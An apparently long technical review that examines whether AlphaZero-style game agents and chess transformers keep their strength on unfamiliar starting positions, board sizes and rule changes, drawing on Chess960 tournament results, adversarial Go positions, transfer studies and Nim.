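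With complete game records, researchers can check for repeated games. In one of Flick and colleagues' studies, no two of the 1,800 games shared their first 20 half-moves. In a later study with longer set openings, they found seven repeated games among more than 10,000, and these changed the affected opening's score by less than a point. They couldn't check their first study because they had kept only screenshots of the totals.

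### A better test

A stronger version of the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe experiment could look like this:

| Part of the test | Proposed number |
|---|---|
| Trained networks | 20: ten trained with the brick at D4, ten with it at D3 or D4 |
| Boards | Ten, one for each brick position that rotation and reflection can't turn into another |
| Openings | 100 on each board, with two moves by each player |
| Opponents | Three: Minimax, MCTS 10000 and an AlphaZero agent trained on all 49 brick squares |
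| Games | 3,000 for each network, or 60,000 in total |

An oracle, a solver that gives the perfect move in every position, would choose 100 openings for each board. The first player could force a win from 50 of them, and the second player from the rest. The network under test would always take the winning side, so it would play as both first and second player, and every loss would result from its own mistake. Building the oracle is the hardest part. If the early positions proved too hard to solve, longer openings would make the task easier by leaving fewer empty squares.

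Two more players should play the same 3,000 games. One is an untrained network with the same search, which would show how much of an agent's score comes from search alone. The other is MCTS with as much time per move as AlphaZero, which would allow a fair comparison of the two methods.

With 100 games against each opponent on each board, a single network's win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Tan and Motani played ten games on each brick square, which is too few to tell which boards are hard. In a check by Flick and colleagues on Connect Four, where the centre column is the only winning first move, opening in the centre won 63.1% of 290 games, and no other column won more than 45.2%. But in batches of ten games per column, the centre came first or tied for first in only 20 of 29 batches.

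The main result would be each network's drop, its win rate at D4 minus its average on the boards it hadn't trained on. The spread among the ten networks' drops would show how much depends on luck in training. If the drops had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would be accurate to about 11 points either way. The existing test of all the brick squares found a drop of about 26 points with 1,000 simulations and 73 with 100, so an effect of either size would be clear. If all ten fixed-start networks also did badly at E5, one unlucky training run would be unlikely to be the cause.

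Playing the games would be feasible. At Tan and Motani's speed of about six seconds per move with 100 simulations, and assuming the tested agent makes ten moves per game, 60,000 games would take around six weeks on one computer, not counting the opponents' moves. Faster code would shorten this a great deal. Jones's Hex program ran many games in parallel and finished about 1,000 a second on one graphics processor. Training would take longer. Tan and Motani's agent took two weeks to train, so 20 networks would take 40 weeks on one machine, or two weeks on 20 machines.

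The experimenters should fix the boards and openings before seeing any results, and record the random seed and every move of each game. The move records would show whether the fixed-start networks do lose through D4.

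## Whether the failure appears in chess with shuffled pieces

Chess has much stronger programs than Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, and it already has a variant that changes the starting position. In Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess, the back-rank pieces start in one of 960 arrangements.

In chess with shuffled pieces, the pawns start in their usual places, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. That leaves 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 to place the queen and 10 to place the knights. The king and rooks take the last three squares in the only order the rules allow, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 arrangements. One is the ordinary starting position, and an agent trained only on ordinary chess never started a training game from any of the other 959.

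### A larger change that wears off

Apart from castling, Chess960 has the same rules as ordinary chess. Castling moves the king and a rook together, usually to make the king safer. In Chess960, the two pieces finish on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they started.

In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, Sadler (2021) analyses a game in which White's back rank, from left to right, was bishop, knight, knight, rook, queen, bishop, king, rook. The king started on g1, where it normally arrives by castling. Castling queenside would move the king four squares to c1 and leave the rook on d1. One pawn move would give the corner bishop an open long diagonal, which takes two moves in ordinary chess. An agent that has only played from the usual starting position has no experience of openings like this.

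Most Chess960 starting positions involve a bigger change than moving a brick one step. Of the 959 positions other than the usual one, only 14 differ from it by a single swap of two pieces.

The effect of shuffling the pieces can fade during a Chess960 game, because the pieces leave their starting squares and can reach positions that also arise in ordinary chess. According to *TCEC FRC2* (2020), a page from a Chess960 blog, the two games start to look alike once both kings have settled, usually after castling. An agent that gets through the opening without serious damage may then face positions similar to those it was trained on.

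### What Leela had trained on

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is the obvious program to test because it follows AlphaZero's design and plays in public tournaments. Version 0.23, released in December 2019, supported Chess960 castling, but the project had "no training code yet" for Chess960, according to *Lc0 v0.23.0 has been released* (crem, 2019).

In April 2020, in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, Karlson Pfannschmidt announced on behalf of the Leela team a small trial network trained on Chess960. The network was at a very early stage, and a tester in the thread found it weak. The same tester had got surprisingly good Chess960 results from a related program, Allie, using a network trained on ordinary chess, and guessed that a network trained on Chess960 would be 100 to 150 Elo points stronger. According to the notes for Lc0 version 0.25, released that spring, everything needed to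 start training was ready.

The release notes show when training became possible, but not how much took place. The most specific evidence comes from a forum discussion during a Chess960 tournament that November. In *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, Nay Lin Tun (2020) wrote that Leela's main training run had briefly used an opening book with a few Chess960 positions, and that the team dropped the book because it brought no improvement. Another poster quoted Tilps, a Leela developer, who agreed that the main run had included some Chess960 positions. Tilps didn't know whether any of those games had gone into J92, the separate series of networks that Leela used in the tournament.

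Tilps also pointed out that the network was not adapted to Chess960 castling. For example, it had no way to identify which of the opponent's rooks could still castle. In ordinary chess the rook's location is obvious, so the network's input only needs to include the sides on which castling is still possible. In Chess960 that information can be ambiguous.

Leela's 2020 network therefore probably had little or no training with shuffled pieces. This evidence is second-hand, from a forum, and applies only to that network.

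### How Leela did against Stockfish

The tournament was the second Chess960 event of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between chess programs. Sixteen programs played through three rounds of leagues. Leela finished first in the last league, ahead of Stockfish, and the two met in a 50-game final. Leela lost 8 games and drew the other 42.

Stockfish was also beating Leela in ordinary chess at the time, so the shuffled-chess result needs to be compared with Leela's results there. Leela's tournament records include a 100-game final against Stockfish in ordinary chess from the same autumn, played with a network from the same J92 series. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists a similar pair of finals from 2019, one in each kind of chess, for AllieStein, another program built around a neural network.

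| Stockfish's opponent | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| AllieStein 0.5, 2019 | 5 wins, 81 draws, 14 losses (45.5%) | 0 wins, 10 draws, 10 losses (25%) |
| Leela, 2020 | 9 wins, 73 draws, 18 losses (45.5%) | 0 wins, 42 draws, 8 losses (42%) |

Leela's score was 3.5 points lower in Chess960. With this many games, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points, so the two finals don't show that Leela got worse relative to Stockfish. AllieStein's score fell by 20.5 points, well above the 12 or so that chance could produce. In Elo terms, AllieStein's deficit against Stockfish grew from about 31 points to 191, while Leela's grew from 31 to 56.

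A change in Stockfish may explain why shuffled pieces appeared to weaken AllieStein so much more than Leela. In 2019 Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written rules, which apply to any arrangement of pieces. By November 2020 it used a neural network. A poster in Nay Lin Tun's thread said that this network had not trained on Chess960 at all and was "quite bad at it". If the shuffled pieces weakened both Leela and Stockfish, the score between them could stay much the same. The 2019 match may therefore be the better measure of how much an unfamiliar starting position weakens a neural network. It lasted only 20 games, though, and AllieStein may not have used the same network in both finals.

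Other estimates from the forum also suggest a moderate loss of strength. One poster wrote that older Leela networks played more than 50 Elo points below their usual standard in Chess960. Another noted that Leela drew all six games against the program Ethereal, although Leela was about 200 points stronger in ordinary chess. With a lead of that size, Leela would be expected to score about 4.6 points from six games, but it scored 3. However, six games is a very small sample, and top programs often draw.

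Leela did not fail with shuffled pieces the way the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent failed. It won a league that included Stockfish, which an agent that had only memorised the usual start could not have done. But unlike the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent, Leela could return to familiar positions during a game, and its search was far larger. It ran on four data-centre graphics processors in that autumn's ordinary final, while the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent never had more than 1,000 simulations per move. The results show that the whole program copes with shuffled pieces, but not how well its network would cope without search.

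### Later events up to 2025

Chessdom lists nine more finals with shuffled pieces between Leela and Stockfish, from the winter of 2021–22 to the autumn of 2025. In some of them, White and Black started with different arrangements. Leela won 100 of the 450 games, drew 215 and lost 135, a score of 46.1%. In seven finals of ordinary chess between 2021 and 2025, it scored 44.1% against Stockfish over 700 games. So Leela has scored at least as well against Stockfish with shuffled pieces as in ordinary chess.

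The list covers only events that Stockfish won, so it leaves out the third Chess960 event. Leela's many wins in the later finals don't necessarily mean it improved after its winless final in 2020. In 2022 the organisers used openings that strongly favoured one side, at least in the semifinals, which makes wins more common for both players.

These later events are also weaker evidence about unfamiliar starts, because developers had time to prepare their programs. In 2022, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Fischer Random Chess final to cap quadruple crown*, Ethereal used a network optimised for Chess960 and won its opening league ahead of Leela. Leela and Stockfish may have trained on shuffled starts by then too. If so, their results don't show how well they could play Chess960 without training on it.

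### A network without search

Testing a network without search is one way to see what it has learned. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with transformers, the type of network used in language models. They took positions from 10 million human games on the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained the networks to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, a network rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

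Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz chess, playing almost entirely against other programs. In Chess960, also against programs, its rating was 1539. If both ratings were on one scale, a player rated 1539 would score about 5% against one rated 2054. The researchers concluded that the change to Chess960 was too great for their models to handle.

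The drop is severe, but the figure is rough. Lichess keeps separate ratings for Chess960, so 1539 in Chess960 is not exactly equivalent to 1539 in blitz. The paper gives no margin of error or number of games for the Chess960 rating. Ruoss and colleagues also tested only their smallest network this way, and their largest was about 245 points stronger in ordinary chess against programs.

The network probably hadn't memorised its openings move by move. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the network was trained on the usual start and the common openings only a handful of times. It could still have learned to rely on features that all the early positions shared, such as a king on e1 with a rook in each corner, much as the fixed-start agent relied on a brick at D4.

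### First moves in a larger network

Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the same collection of positions to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. They didn't restrict it to legal moves, so they could also check whether it had learned the rules.

One test used the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions. The network made a legal first move in 96.45% of them, compared with 100% of ordinary test positions. The test also measured how often the network's move was among Stockfish's top choices.

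| Network's move is among Stockfish's | Ordinary test positions | Chess960 starts | Random choice from 12 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 56.3% | 22.7% | 8% |
| Top 3 | 79.5% | 52.2% | 25% |
| Top 5 | 86.6% | 66.4% | 42% |
| Top 10 | 94.2% | 88.8% | 83% |

The last column takes into account the small number of choices at the start of a game. Only pawns and knights can move, and if pawns advance only by two squares, there are about 12 moves to choose from. The 88.8% in the bottom row is therefore hardly better than chance. The 22.7% in the top row is clearly better than chance, and it may understate the network's skill because several first moves are often about equally good.

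The network's first move was a pawn to d4 or c4 in 695 of the 959 starts, while Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 267. Stockfish varied its first moves much more and often advanced pawns near the edge of the board, which the network hardly ever did. Both d4 and c4 are standard first moves in ordinary chess, and the network seems to have kept playing them without adjusting enough to the new positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

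### The same opponents in both games

Mészáros and colleagues then entered the network in two tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. Each pair played 100 games of ordinary chess and 100 of Chess960, with each player taking White in half of them.

| Player | Score in ordinary chess | Score in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 75% | 79% |
| Stockfish level 3 | 64% | 71% |
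| Transformer | 61% | 36% |
| Stockfish level 2 | 46% | 52% |
| Stockfish level 1 | 34% | 39% |
| Stockfish level 0 | 19% | 23% |

The network fell from third place to fifth. The five versions of Stockfish stayed in the same order, and each gained a few points as the network's score fell. Since the opponents were the same and each score covers 500 games, this is good evidence that the network plays Chess960 worse than ordinary chess. It still beat the weakest version of Stockfish overall and scored more than a third of the available points, so it kept a fair amount of its skill.

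The drop is more surprising because the network took over each Chess960 game only after Stockfish had played the first ten moves, when many of the pieces would have left their starting squares. Either ten moves are too few for the positions to resemble those of ordinary chess, or the network also has trouble with later positions that come from an unusual start. The comparison was also a little uneven, since the ordinary games began from well-known openings that had probably come up in the network's training.

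Illegal moves may account for part of the drop. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If illegal moves were spread evenly, a network making 40 moves per game would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games and 23% of Chess960 games. How much this hurt the network depends on how the tournament handled illegal moves.

### Why the Lichess ratings hardly changed

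On Lichess, the same network seemed to play ordinary chess and Chess960 equally well. After 100 games of each, its rating was 1550 in ordinary bullet chess, a very fast form of the game, and 1571 in Chess960, with margins of error of about 50 points.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents explain the difference. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way from any starting position, but people rely on openings and patterns they remember. If shuffled pieces make human opponents worse too, the network can play worse without its rating falling.

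The network also met very different opponents in the two games. Mészáros and colleagues couldn't control who challenged it.

| On Lichess | Ordinary bullet | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's rating | 1550 | 1571 |
| Opponents' average rating | 1572 | 2041 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 57% |
| Wins, draws and losses | 24%, 41%, 35% | 23%, 14%, 63% |

The shift from programs to people as opponents could have hidden a large drop in playing strength. In ordinary chess, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2299 against programs and 2895 against people. The Chess960 games of Mészáros and colleagues included four times as many human opponents. If their network also did better against people, this would have raised its Chess960 rating.

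The Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with the game results. The network scored 30%, counting draws as half. If its opponents had all been rated 2041, that score would indicate a rating of about 1890, not 1571. The score and the rating can both be right if the opponents varied widely in strength and the network lost to very strong ones but scored against weak ones. But a rating based on such varied opponents is a poor measure of a change in skill.

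Draws also complicate the comparison. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The network's only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a repetition is coming. It drew 41% of its ordinary chess games on Lichess, compared with 5% of its games in the tournament. It may have drawn some Lichess games it could have won, which would have lowered its rating in ordinary chess.

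The tournament is therefore the better evidence. Its result matches that of Ruoss and colleagues, who also used mostly computer opponents. Shuffled pieces seem to weaken these networks, and the nearly equal Lichess ratings are weak evidence against that.

### A changed layout and a changed goal

Mészáros and colleagues also ran a tournament of Horde, the variant with 36 white pawns and no white king. Compared with standard chess, Horde changes White's army and Black's goal. Their network came last, with a score of 15%.

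The network won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but 76 is the total for both colours, and the table of results implies 45 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network did better with a new goal than with a new layout. However, the difference between 31 and 45 wins is small enough to be due to chance, and Black also has a slight advantage in Horde.

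### How far these results apply to AlphaZero-style agents

The two transformers learned by imitating Stockfish on positions from human games, whereas an AlphaZero-style agent learns by playing against itself. Human games contain many mistakes and odd plans, so the transformers may have seen a wider range of positions than self-play would have produced. An AlphaZero-style network could therefore depend more on the usual starting position, but neither study can show this.

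Castling is also recorded differently. In ordinary chess, programs record it as the king moving two squares, such as e1 to g1. In Chess960, they usually record it as the king moving onto its own rook, because the king may travel any distance or none. The transformers had no training examples of castling in this form, so some of their lost strength may come from the unfamiliar notation rather than from poor judgement about shuffled pieces.

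The transformers' lack of search matters most. Ruoss and colleagues measured how much search adds in ordinary chess. AlphaZero's rating was 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Without search, it was 1777 when AlphaZero played the move with the highest policy prior and 1992 when it chose moves by value estimate alone. Leela gained 440 to 566 points from the same amount of search. That much search could make up for many of a network's mistakes in an unfamiliar opening, which would fit Leela's good results. Leela's network may also handle shuffled pieces better than the transformers do. Testing it without search in both ordinary and shuffled chess would help separate these explanations.

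### DeepMind's chess variants

In DeepMind's 2020 study of chess variants, AlphaZero learned to play nine altered versions of chess well. Tomašev and colleagues allowed pawns to move sideways, for example, or made stalemate a win. They trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each version and tested it on that version, so the study shows that the method can learn many kinds of chess, but not how an agent trained on one kind would play another. They also left out any change to the arrangement of the pieces, which excludes Chess960.

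One of their variants, No-castling chess, still comes close to a shifted start. The pieces begin in their usual places but neither side may castle, which is the same as starting an ordinary game after both players have lost the right to castle. An agent trained on ordinary chess has trained on positions without castling rights, but only from later in the game.

AlphaZero agents trained on ordinary chess and on No-castling chess open differently. In ordinary chess, when White advances the king's pawn two squares, the agent strongly prefers a reply called the Berlin Defence, in which White's main continuation is to castle. The agent trained without castling has no similarly strong preference. Tomašev and colleagues used the policy prior to estimate the number of plausible ways to play the next 20 half-moves, and got about 20 billion in ordinary chess and 810 billion in No-castling chess. An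 agent that used its prior from ordinary chess in No-castling chess would start by preferring lines that no longer work in the same way.

The missing test could use the study's agents. The agent trained on ordinary chess would play No-castling chess against the agent trained on that variant, with the same number of simulations for both. An even score would mean that the ordinary training had carried over. The same design would work for Chess960, with one Leela network trained only on the usual starting position and another trained on all 960. The match could begin with the 14 arrangements that are one swap away from the usual one, then move on to the rest, to show whether the loss in playing strength grows with the size of the change.

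## Whether it appears with extra stones, other board sizes or changed rules

Shuffling the back rank in chess changes many pieces at once, while adding a stone in Go is a much smaller change. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and late in a game an extra stone at many points makes no difference to who wins. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for extra stones that would not affect who wins but would make a strong program choose a bad move.

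### Extra stones in Go

Lan and colleagues called a stone meaningless if adding it, with the same player still to move, changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. They estimated this chance using the Go program KataGo with 800 simulations per move. They considered only stones inside territory that one side already controlled, where people can usually see that a move achieves nothing.

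Their attack took a finished game and looked for a position to spoil:

1. It worked backwards from the last position, listing the meaningless stones at each point.
2. It added one of these stones and checked which move the target program chose. If no single stone worked anywhere in the game, it tried pairs of one black and one white stone.
3. It counted a success if the program's original move was sound but its new move cut the chance of winning by at least 50 points, according to the examiner.
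4. It also required the original move to be good in the new position, and the new move to be bad in the original one.

Because the examiner's network could make the same mistake as the target's, Lan and colleagues made the examiner look at the original move in the new position before judging it. A similar attack tried to change a roughly correct value estimate into one that was wrong by at least 50 points.

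Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games. With up to two stones added, the networks without search chose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games and gave wrong value estimates in 98% to 100%, depending on the program. They then tested KataGo with search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Bad move, one stone added | Bad move, up to two stones | Wrong value estimate, up to two stones |
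|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

A small amount of search helped little, but 50 simulations helped a good deal. In one of the remaining failures, KataGo's search missed the winning move because the move's prior was too low. The same may have happened with D4 in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe.

These percentages are the share of games in which the attack found at least one altered position that led to a mistake, out of about 600,000 possible altered positions per game on average. Against KataGo with 50 simulations, the attack on its moves evaluated nearly 90,000 positions per game. A stone added at random would therefore very rarely make KataGo blunder. The weakest target was the value estimate of a program called CGI, which went wrong after about 40 evaluations.

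Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other ten after longer thought. They recognised every blunder by a network without search. Programs with search tended to make subtler blunders, and the players recognised only 70% of these.

Move order caused some of the failures. Go networks receive the recent moves as well as the current board, and the attack entered its stones as the latest moves. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy prior with its prior for the same board under a different move order. The attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84% to 58% when it added one stone, and from 100% to 89% when it added up to two. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network receives no move history, so this weakness can't explain its losses.

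Lan and colleagues placed the stones themselves and had no way to steer a real game into these positions. KataGo has a different weakness that an opponent can reach from the empty board by legal play alone, so it reflects a gap in what self-play covers rather than a changed starting position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents a program trained to beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then captures the ring. Amateurs can beat this program, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. KataGo's developer then started 0.08% of training games from such positions, and later versions learned to beat that attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) presents new attackers, one of which won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that used 65,536 simulations per move. Nine rounds of training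 against successive attackers did not solve the problem, and neither did replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training on blind spots continued through 2025.

### Carrying a network to another board

A different board size is a larger change, and many networks can't run on one at all. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) used fully convolutional networks, which can. Every layer in such a network applies the same small pattern detectors at every square. The policy output is a grid of scores that matches the board, so a bigger board produces more scores. For the value estimate, the network pools its features over the whole board into a fixed-length summary, then turns that into a single number.

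If the new game has different pieces, the method matches the two games' input grids by what they record. For example, the new game's grid for the first player's pieces uses the weights trained on the equivalent grid in the original game. In tests without further training, grids with no equivalent get weights of zero. The matching ignores differences in the rules, so a piece can keep its weights even if the goal of the game is reversed.

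Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network for 20 hours on each version of nine games. They then ran zero-shot tests, in which a network played a new version without further training. The network played 300 games against the one trained on that version, and both used 800 simulations per move. A score of 50% means the two were equally strong.

| Game | Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
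| Hex | 9×9 | 19×19 | 100% |
| Hex | 19×19 | 9×9 | 0% |
| Hex | 11×11 | 11×11 with the goal reversed | 0% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 9×9 | 13×13 | 44% |
| Gomoku | 9×9 | 19×19 | 19% |
| Breakthrough (a race to the far side) | 8×8, square cells | 10×10, square cells | 77% |
| Breakthrough | 8×8, square cells | Size 8, hexagonal cells | 1% |
| Shogi | Minishogi, 5×5 | Full shogi, 9×9 | 97% |

The perfect score in Hex is less impressive than it looks. Games on large boards take longer, so the 19×19 network got through less training in its 20 hours. It also lost every game on the smaller boards, which suggests that it had not learned much. The 9×9 network clearly learned something that also helped on the larger board, but its score doesn't show that it played as well there as on 9×9. The 97% in shogi should be interpreted with the same caution.

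The loss is clearer in Gomoku. The network trained on 9×9 scored 44% on 13×13, 32% on 15×15 and 19% on 19×19, even though its opponents probably had less training on the larger boards. The 13×13 and 15×15 networks had more similar training times per game. The 13×13 network scored 51% on 15×15, and the 15×15 network scored 41% on 13×13.

Networks usually did much worse after a change of shape or goal. Reversed Hex has the same board and pieces as Hex, but the player who completes a chain loses. A network trained on either version won no games at the other. In Breakthrough, the network trained on square cells scored 1% on hexagonal ones, and 55% after another 20 hours of training on the new board.

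Changing the length of the winning line did little apparent harm in Broken Line, where only diagonal lines count. Networks trained to make lines of five and networks trained to make lines of six scored 47% to 50% at each other's version. But draws counted as half a win, and long diagonals are easy to block, so scores near 50% may mostly reflect draws.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues summarize their later work in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, where they suggest that any score well above zero shows some success. Games against an untrained network would help to interpret scores of zero, since a network can lose every game to a specialist and still play better than an untrained one.

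### Boards as graphs

*Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) replaces the grid with a graph. Each square is a node linked to the squares above, below and beside it, and one extra node links to every square so that information can cross the board quickly. The network updates each node from its neighbours using the same weights everywhere, so it can accept a board of any size. The program also evaluates a few randomly chosen parts of the board and uses the results to adjust the policy prior.

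Their Othello agent trained for three days on boards from 5×5 to 8×8, then beat an AlphaZero agent that had trained for 30 days on the large board used in the test. The 19×19 Hex network had no such advantage in training time over the agent that beat it. Othello agents trained on boards no larger than 9×9 also played well on boards as large as 20×20. Each agent trained on a single graphics card, so the win over AlphaZero is little evidence of how the method would fare against a top program.

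Representing the board as a graph also lets a network move between chess boards of different sizes, though so far with extra training. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, represented moves as links between squares and trained a network on 5×5 chess. The network then learned ordinary 8×8 chess quickly, which shows that the earlier training was useful. It does not show how well the network could play 8×8 chess without further training.

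### A transformer with position labels

*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025) uses a transformer that treats the board as small overlapping patches, one centred on each square. The network adds a learned label for each patch's position, and stretches or shrinks the grid of labels to fit a new board. This lets it play on other board sizes, but what it learned about one part of the board may end up attached to a different part.

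Fujita trained agents on a large or a small board for 1,000 rounds and tested them on both. The table gives Elo ratings for the main version of AlphaViT and for MCTS, which has no network. Ratings can be compared only within a row.

| Test board | AlphaViT trained on this size | AlphaViT trained on the other size | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 1,846 | 1,202 | 1,516 |
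| Connect Four, 5×4 | 1,751 | 1,517 | 1,563 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 1,966 | 1,553 | 1,161 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 | 1,764 | 1,645 | 1,680 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 2,017 | 1,482 | 1,373 |
| Othello, 6×6 | 1,963 | 1,819 | 1,579 |

Every agent was weaker on a board size it had not trained on than the agent trained on that size. Agents trained on the larger board were 119 to 234 Elo points weaker on the smaller one, and agents trained on the smaller board were 413 to 644 points weaker on the larger one. An agent that is 119 points weaker than its opponent has an expected score of about 34%, and one that is 644 points weaker has about 2%.

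Soemers and colleagues had found the opposite in Hex, where networks transferred to larger boards far more successfully than to smaller ones. Fujita gave the agents equal numbers of training rounds instead of equal hours, so the large-board specialists were probably better prepared. That supports the suspicion that some of the perfect scores in Hex came from weak opponents. But the two designs also differ, and the transformer's stretched labels may make larger boards especially difficult.

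On the standard Connect Four board, the agent trained on a smaller board was rated 314 points below MCTS with random play. Its network seems to have guided the search so poorly that using no network would have been better. In Othello, however, both transferred agents were rated above MCTS, so they had kept some useful skill.

### A prescribed opening in WallGo

WallGo is closer to a shifted start because its two versions have the same board and goal. Each player has four stones on a 7×7 board. After placing them, the players take turns moving a stone and building a wall next to it, and whoever encloses more territory wins. One version begins with an empty board. The other, from the Netflix series *The Devil's Plan*, begins with four stones in prescribed places. The order of turns is the same, so players could reach that layout from the empty board, but only if they chose those squares.

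*WallZero* reports the outputs of a network trained from the empty board as the prescribed opening stones were placed one at a time. At each step, the network gave the next prescribed square a probability close to zero. It strongly preferred the middle of the board. Self-play from the empty board would therefore seldom have reached the prescribed opening, even though the rules allowed it.

These squares may be poor choices, so a low prior for them isn't necessarily a mistake. The network's value estimate for Red also generally fell as the stones were placed. This is sensible because Red, who moves first, has an estimated win rate of about 56% from the empty board and 51% from the prescribed opening.

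These outputs don't show how well the empty-board network would play from the prescribed opening. WallZero beat two professional Go players in all eight of their games, including four from that opening, but it used a separately trained network for each version. The missing experiment is a match between the two networks from the prescribed opening, with equal search and each playing both colours. If they scored about the same, the empty-board network could handle an opening that its own play almost never produced.

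### What predicts a successful transfer

Transfers worked best when local patterns kept the same meaning in the new game. Five in a row wins on any Gomoku board, and a chain of neighbouring cells connects two sides of any Hex board. Hexagonal Breakthrough has the same pieces and goal as the square version, but each cell has different neighbours, so a pattern detector trained on square cells responds to arrangements that have a different meaning on hexagonal ones.

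The network must also be able to use a pattern wherever it occurs on the board. Convolutional layers and graph networks make this easier because they apply the same weights at every square. The evidence that sharing weights helps is only suggestive, because no experiment here compared the designs on the same transfer with equal training. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee good play, since the convolutional Gomoku network played worse on larger boards.

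Patterns learned in training can lead to bad moves when the best plan changes. A network that has learned to connect its stones will still try to connect them in reversed Hex, where connecting loses. The altered mazes and Chess960 posed milder forms of this problem.

On this basis, moving the brick should cause a partial loss of skill. Most patterns keep their meaning, but Tan and Motani's network doesn't treat all squares alike, and the open centre changes some of the best moves. The fixed-start agent's results across all 49 brick squares fit this prediction better than its total failure at E5 does. E5 may be more like Lan and colleagues' positions, where KataGo blundered even though the patterns and the best move were unchanged. These factors can help predict typical results, but a strong agent can still have isolated weak spots.

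A fully convolutional network might not fix the problem, because a brick that never moved in training would still be an unfamiliar input anywhere else. One possible way around this is to use a grid that marks which squares exist, as in the input of the game software that Soemers and colleagues used. If Tan and Motani's agent received the brick as a missing square, it would look much like the area beyond the edge of the board, which every training game includes. The experimenters could test this by training one fully convolutional network with the brick in its own grid and another with it as a missing square, both with the brick always at D4. If only the second network won with the brick at E5, the way the network receives the brick would be an important cause of the failure, and an agent might learn more from a single starting position than the original result suggests.

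## Whether strong play from the usual start is strategy or memory

Tan and Motani took the losses at E5 as a sign that their agent had memorised its training board. The wins at D4 are harder to interpret, because an agent could win there either by understanding the game or by memorising good answers for familiar positions.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An expert plays the best move in every position that can legally arise from it. Zhou and Riis compare the champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but can always force the fight onto the savanna. The fighter's unbeaten record therefore doesn't show how a fight in the jungle would go.

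Tan and Motani's agent may not have played at a champion's level even on its training board, because the hard test there was against only one opponent, Minimax. Expertise on that board would also not be enough for a shifted start, since an agent could play every position from the D4 start perfectly and still lose from the E5 start.

### A game where one memorised move is enough

Zhou and Riis tested AlphaZero-style agents on Nim, which has a simple rule for perfect play. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

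A player can find the right move by writing each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. The player to move can force a win if any column has an odd number of 1s, and loses against perfect play if every column has an even number. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5 counters, for example, the player to move can force a win because all three columns have an odd number of 1s.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
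|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take three counters from the heap of five. That leaves 1, 3 and 2, with column counts of 0, 2 and 2. Any reply changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again, until the counters run out.

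On a board with one heap of two and 100 heaps of one, the winning opening is to remove the heap of two. Every later move takes a single counter, so the opponent has to leave the last one. An agent that has memorised this opening is a champion, but to be an expert it would also need to handle positions such as a heap of two with 57 single counters, where the right move is to take only one counter from the heap of two. That requires checking whether the number of single counters is odd or even (its parity).

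Neural networks have trouble learning parity (whether a total is odd or even) because knowing only part of the input doesn't help predict the answer. An extra queen on the visible part of a chess board suggests who is winning even if the rest is hidden, but if a single Nim counter might or might not be there, counting the others doesn't help determine the parity of the total. A network therefore can't improve gradually by learning one piece of the rule at a time.

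### What the Nim agents learned

Zhou and Riis trained agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. They checked the networks against the known rule.

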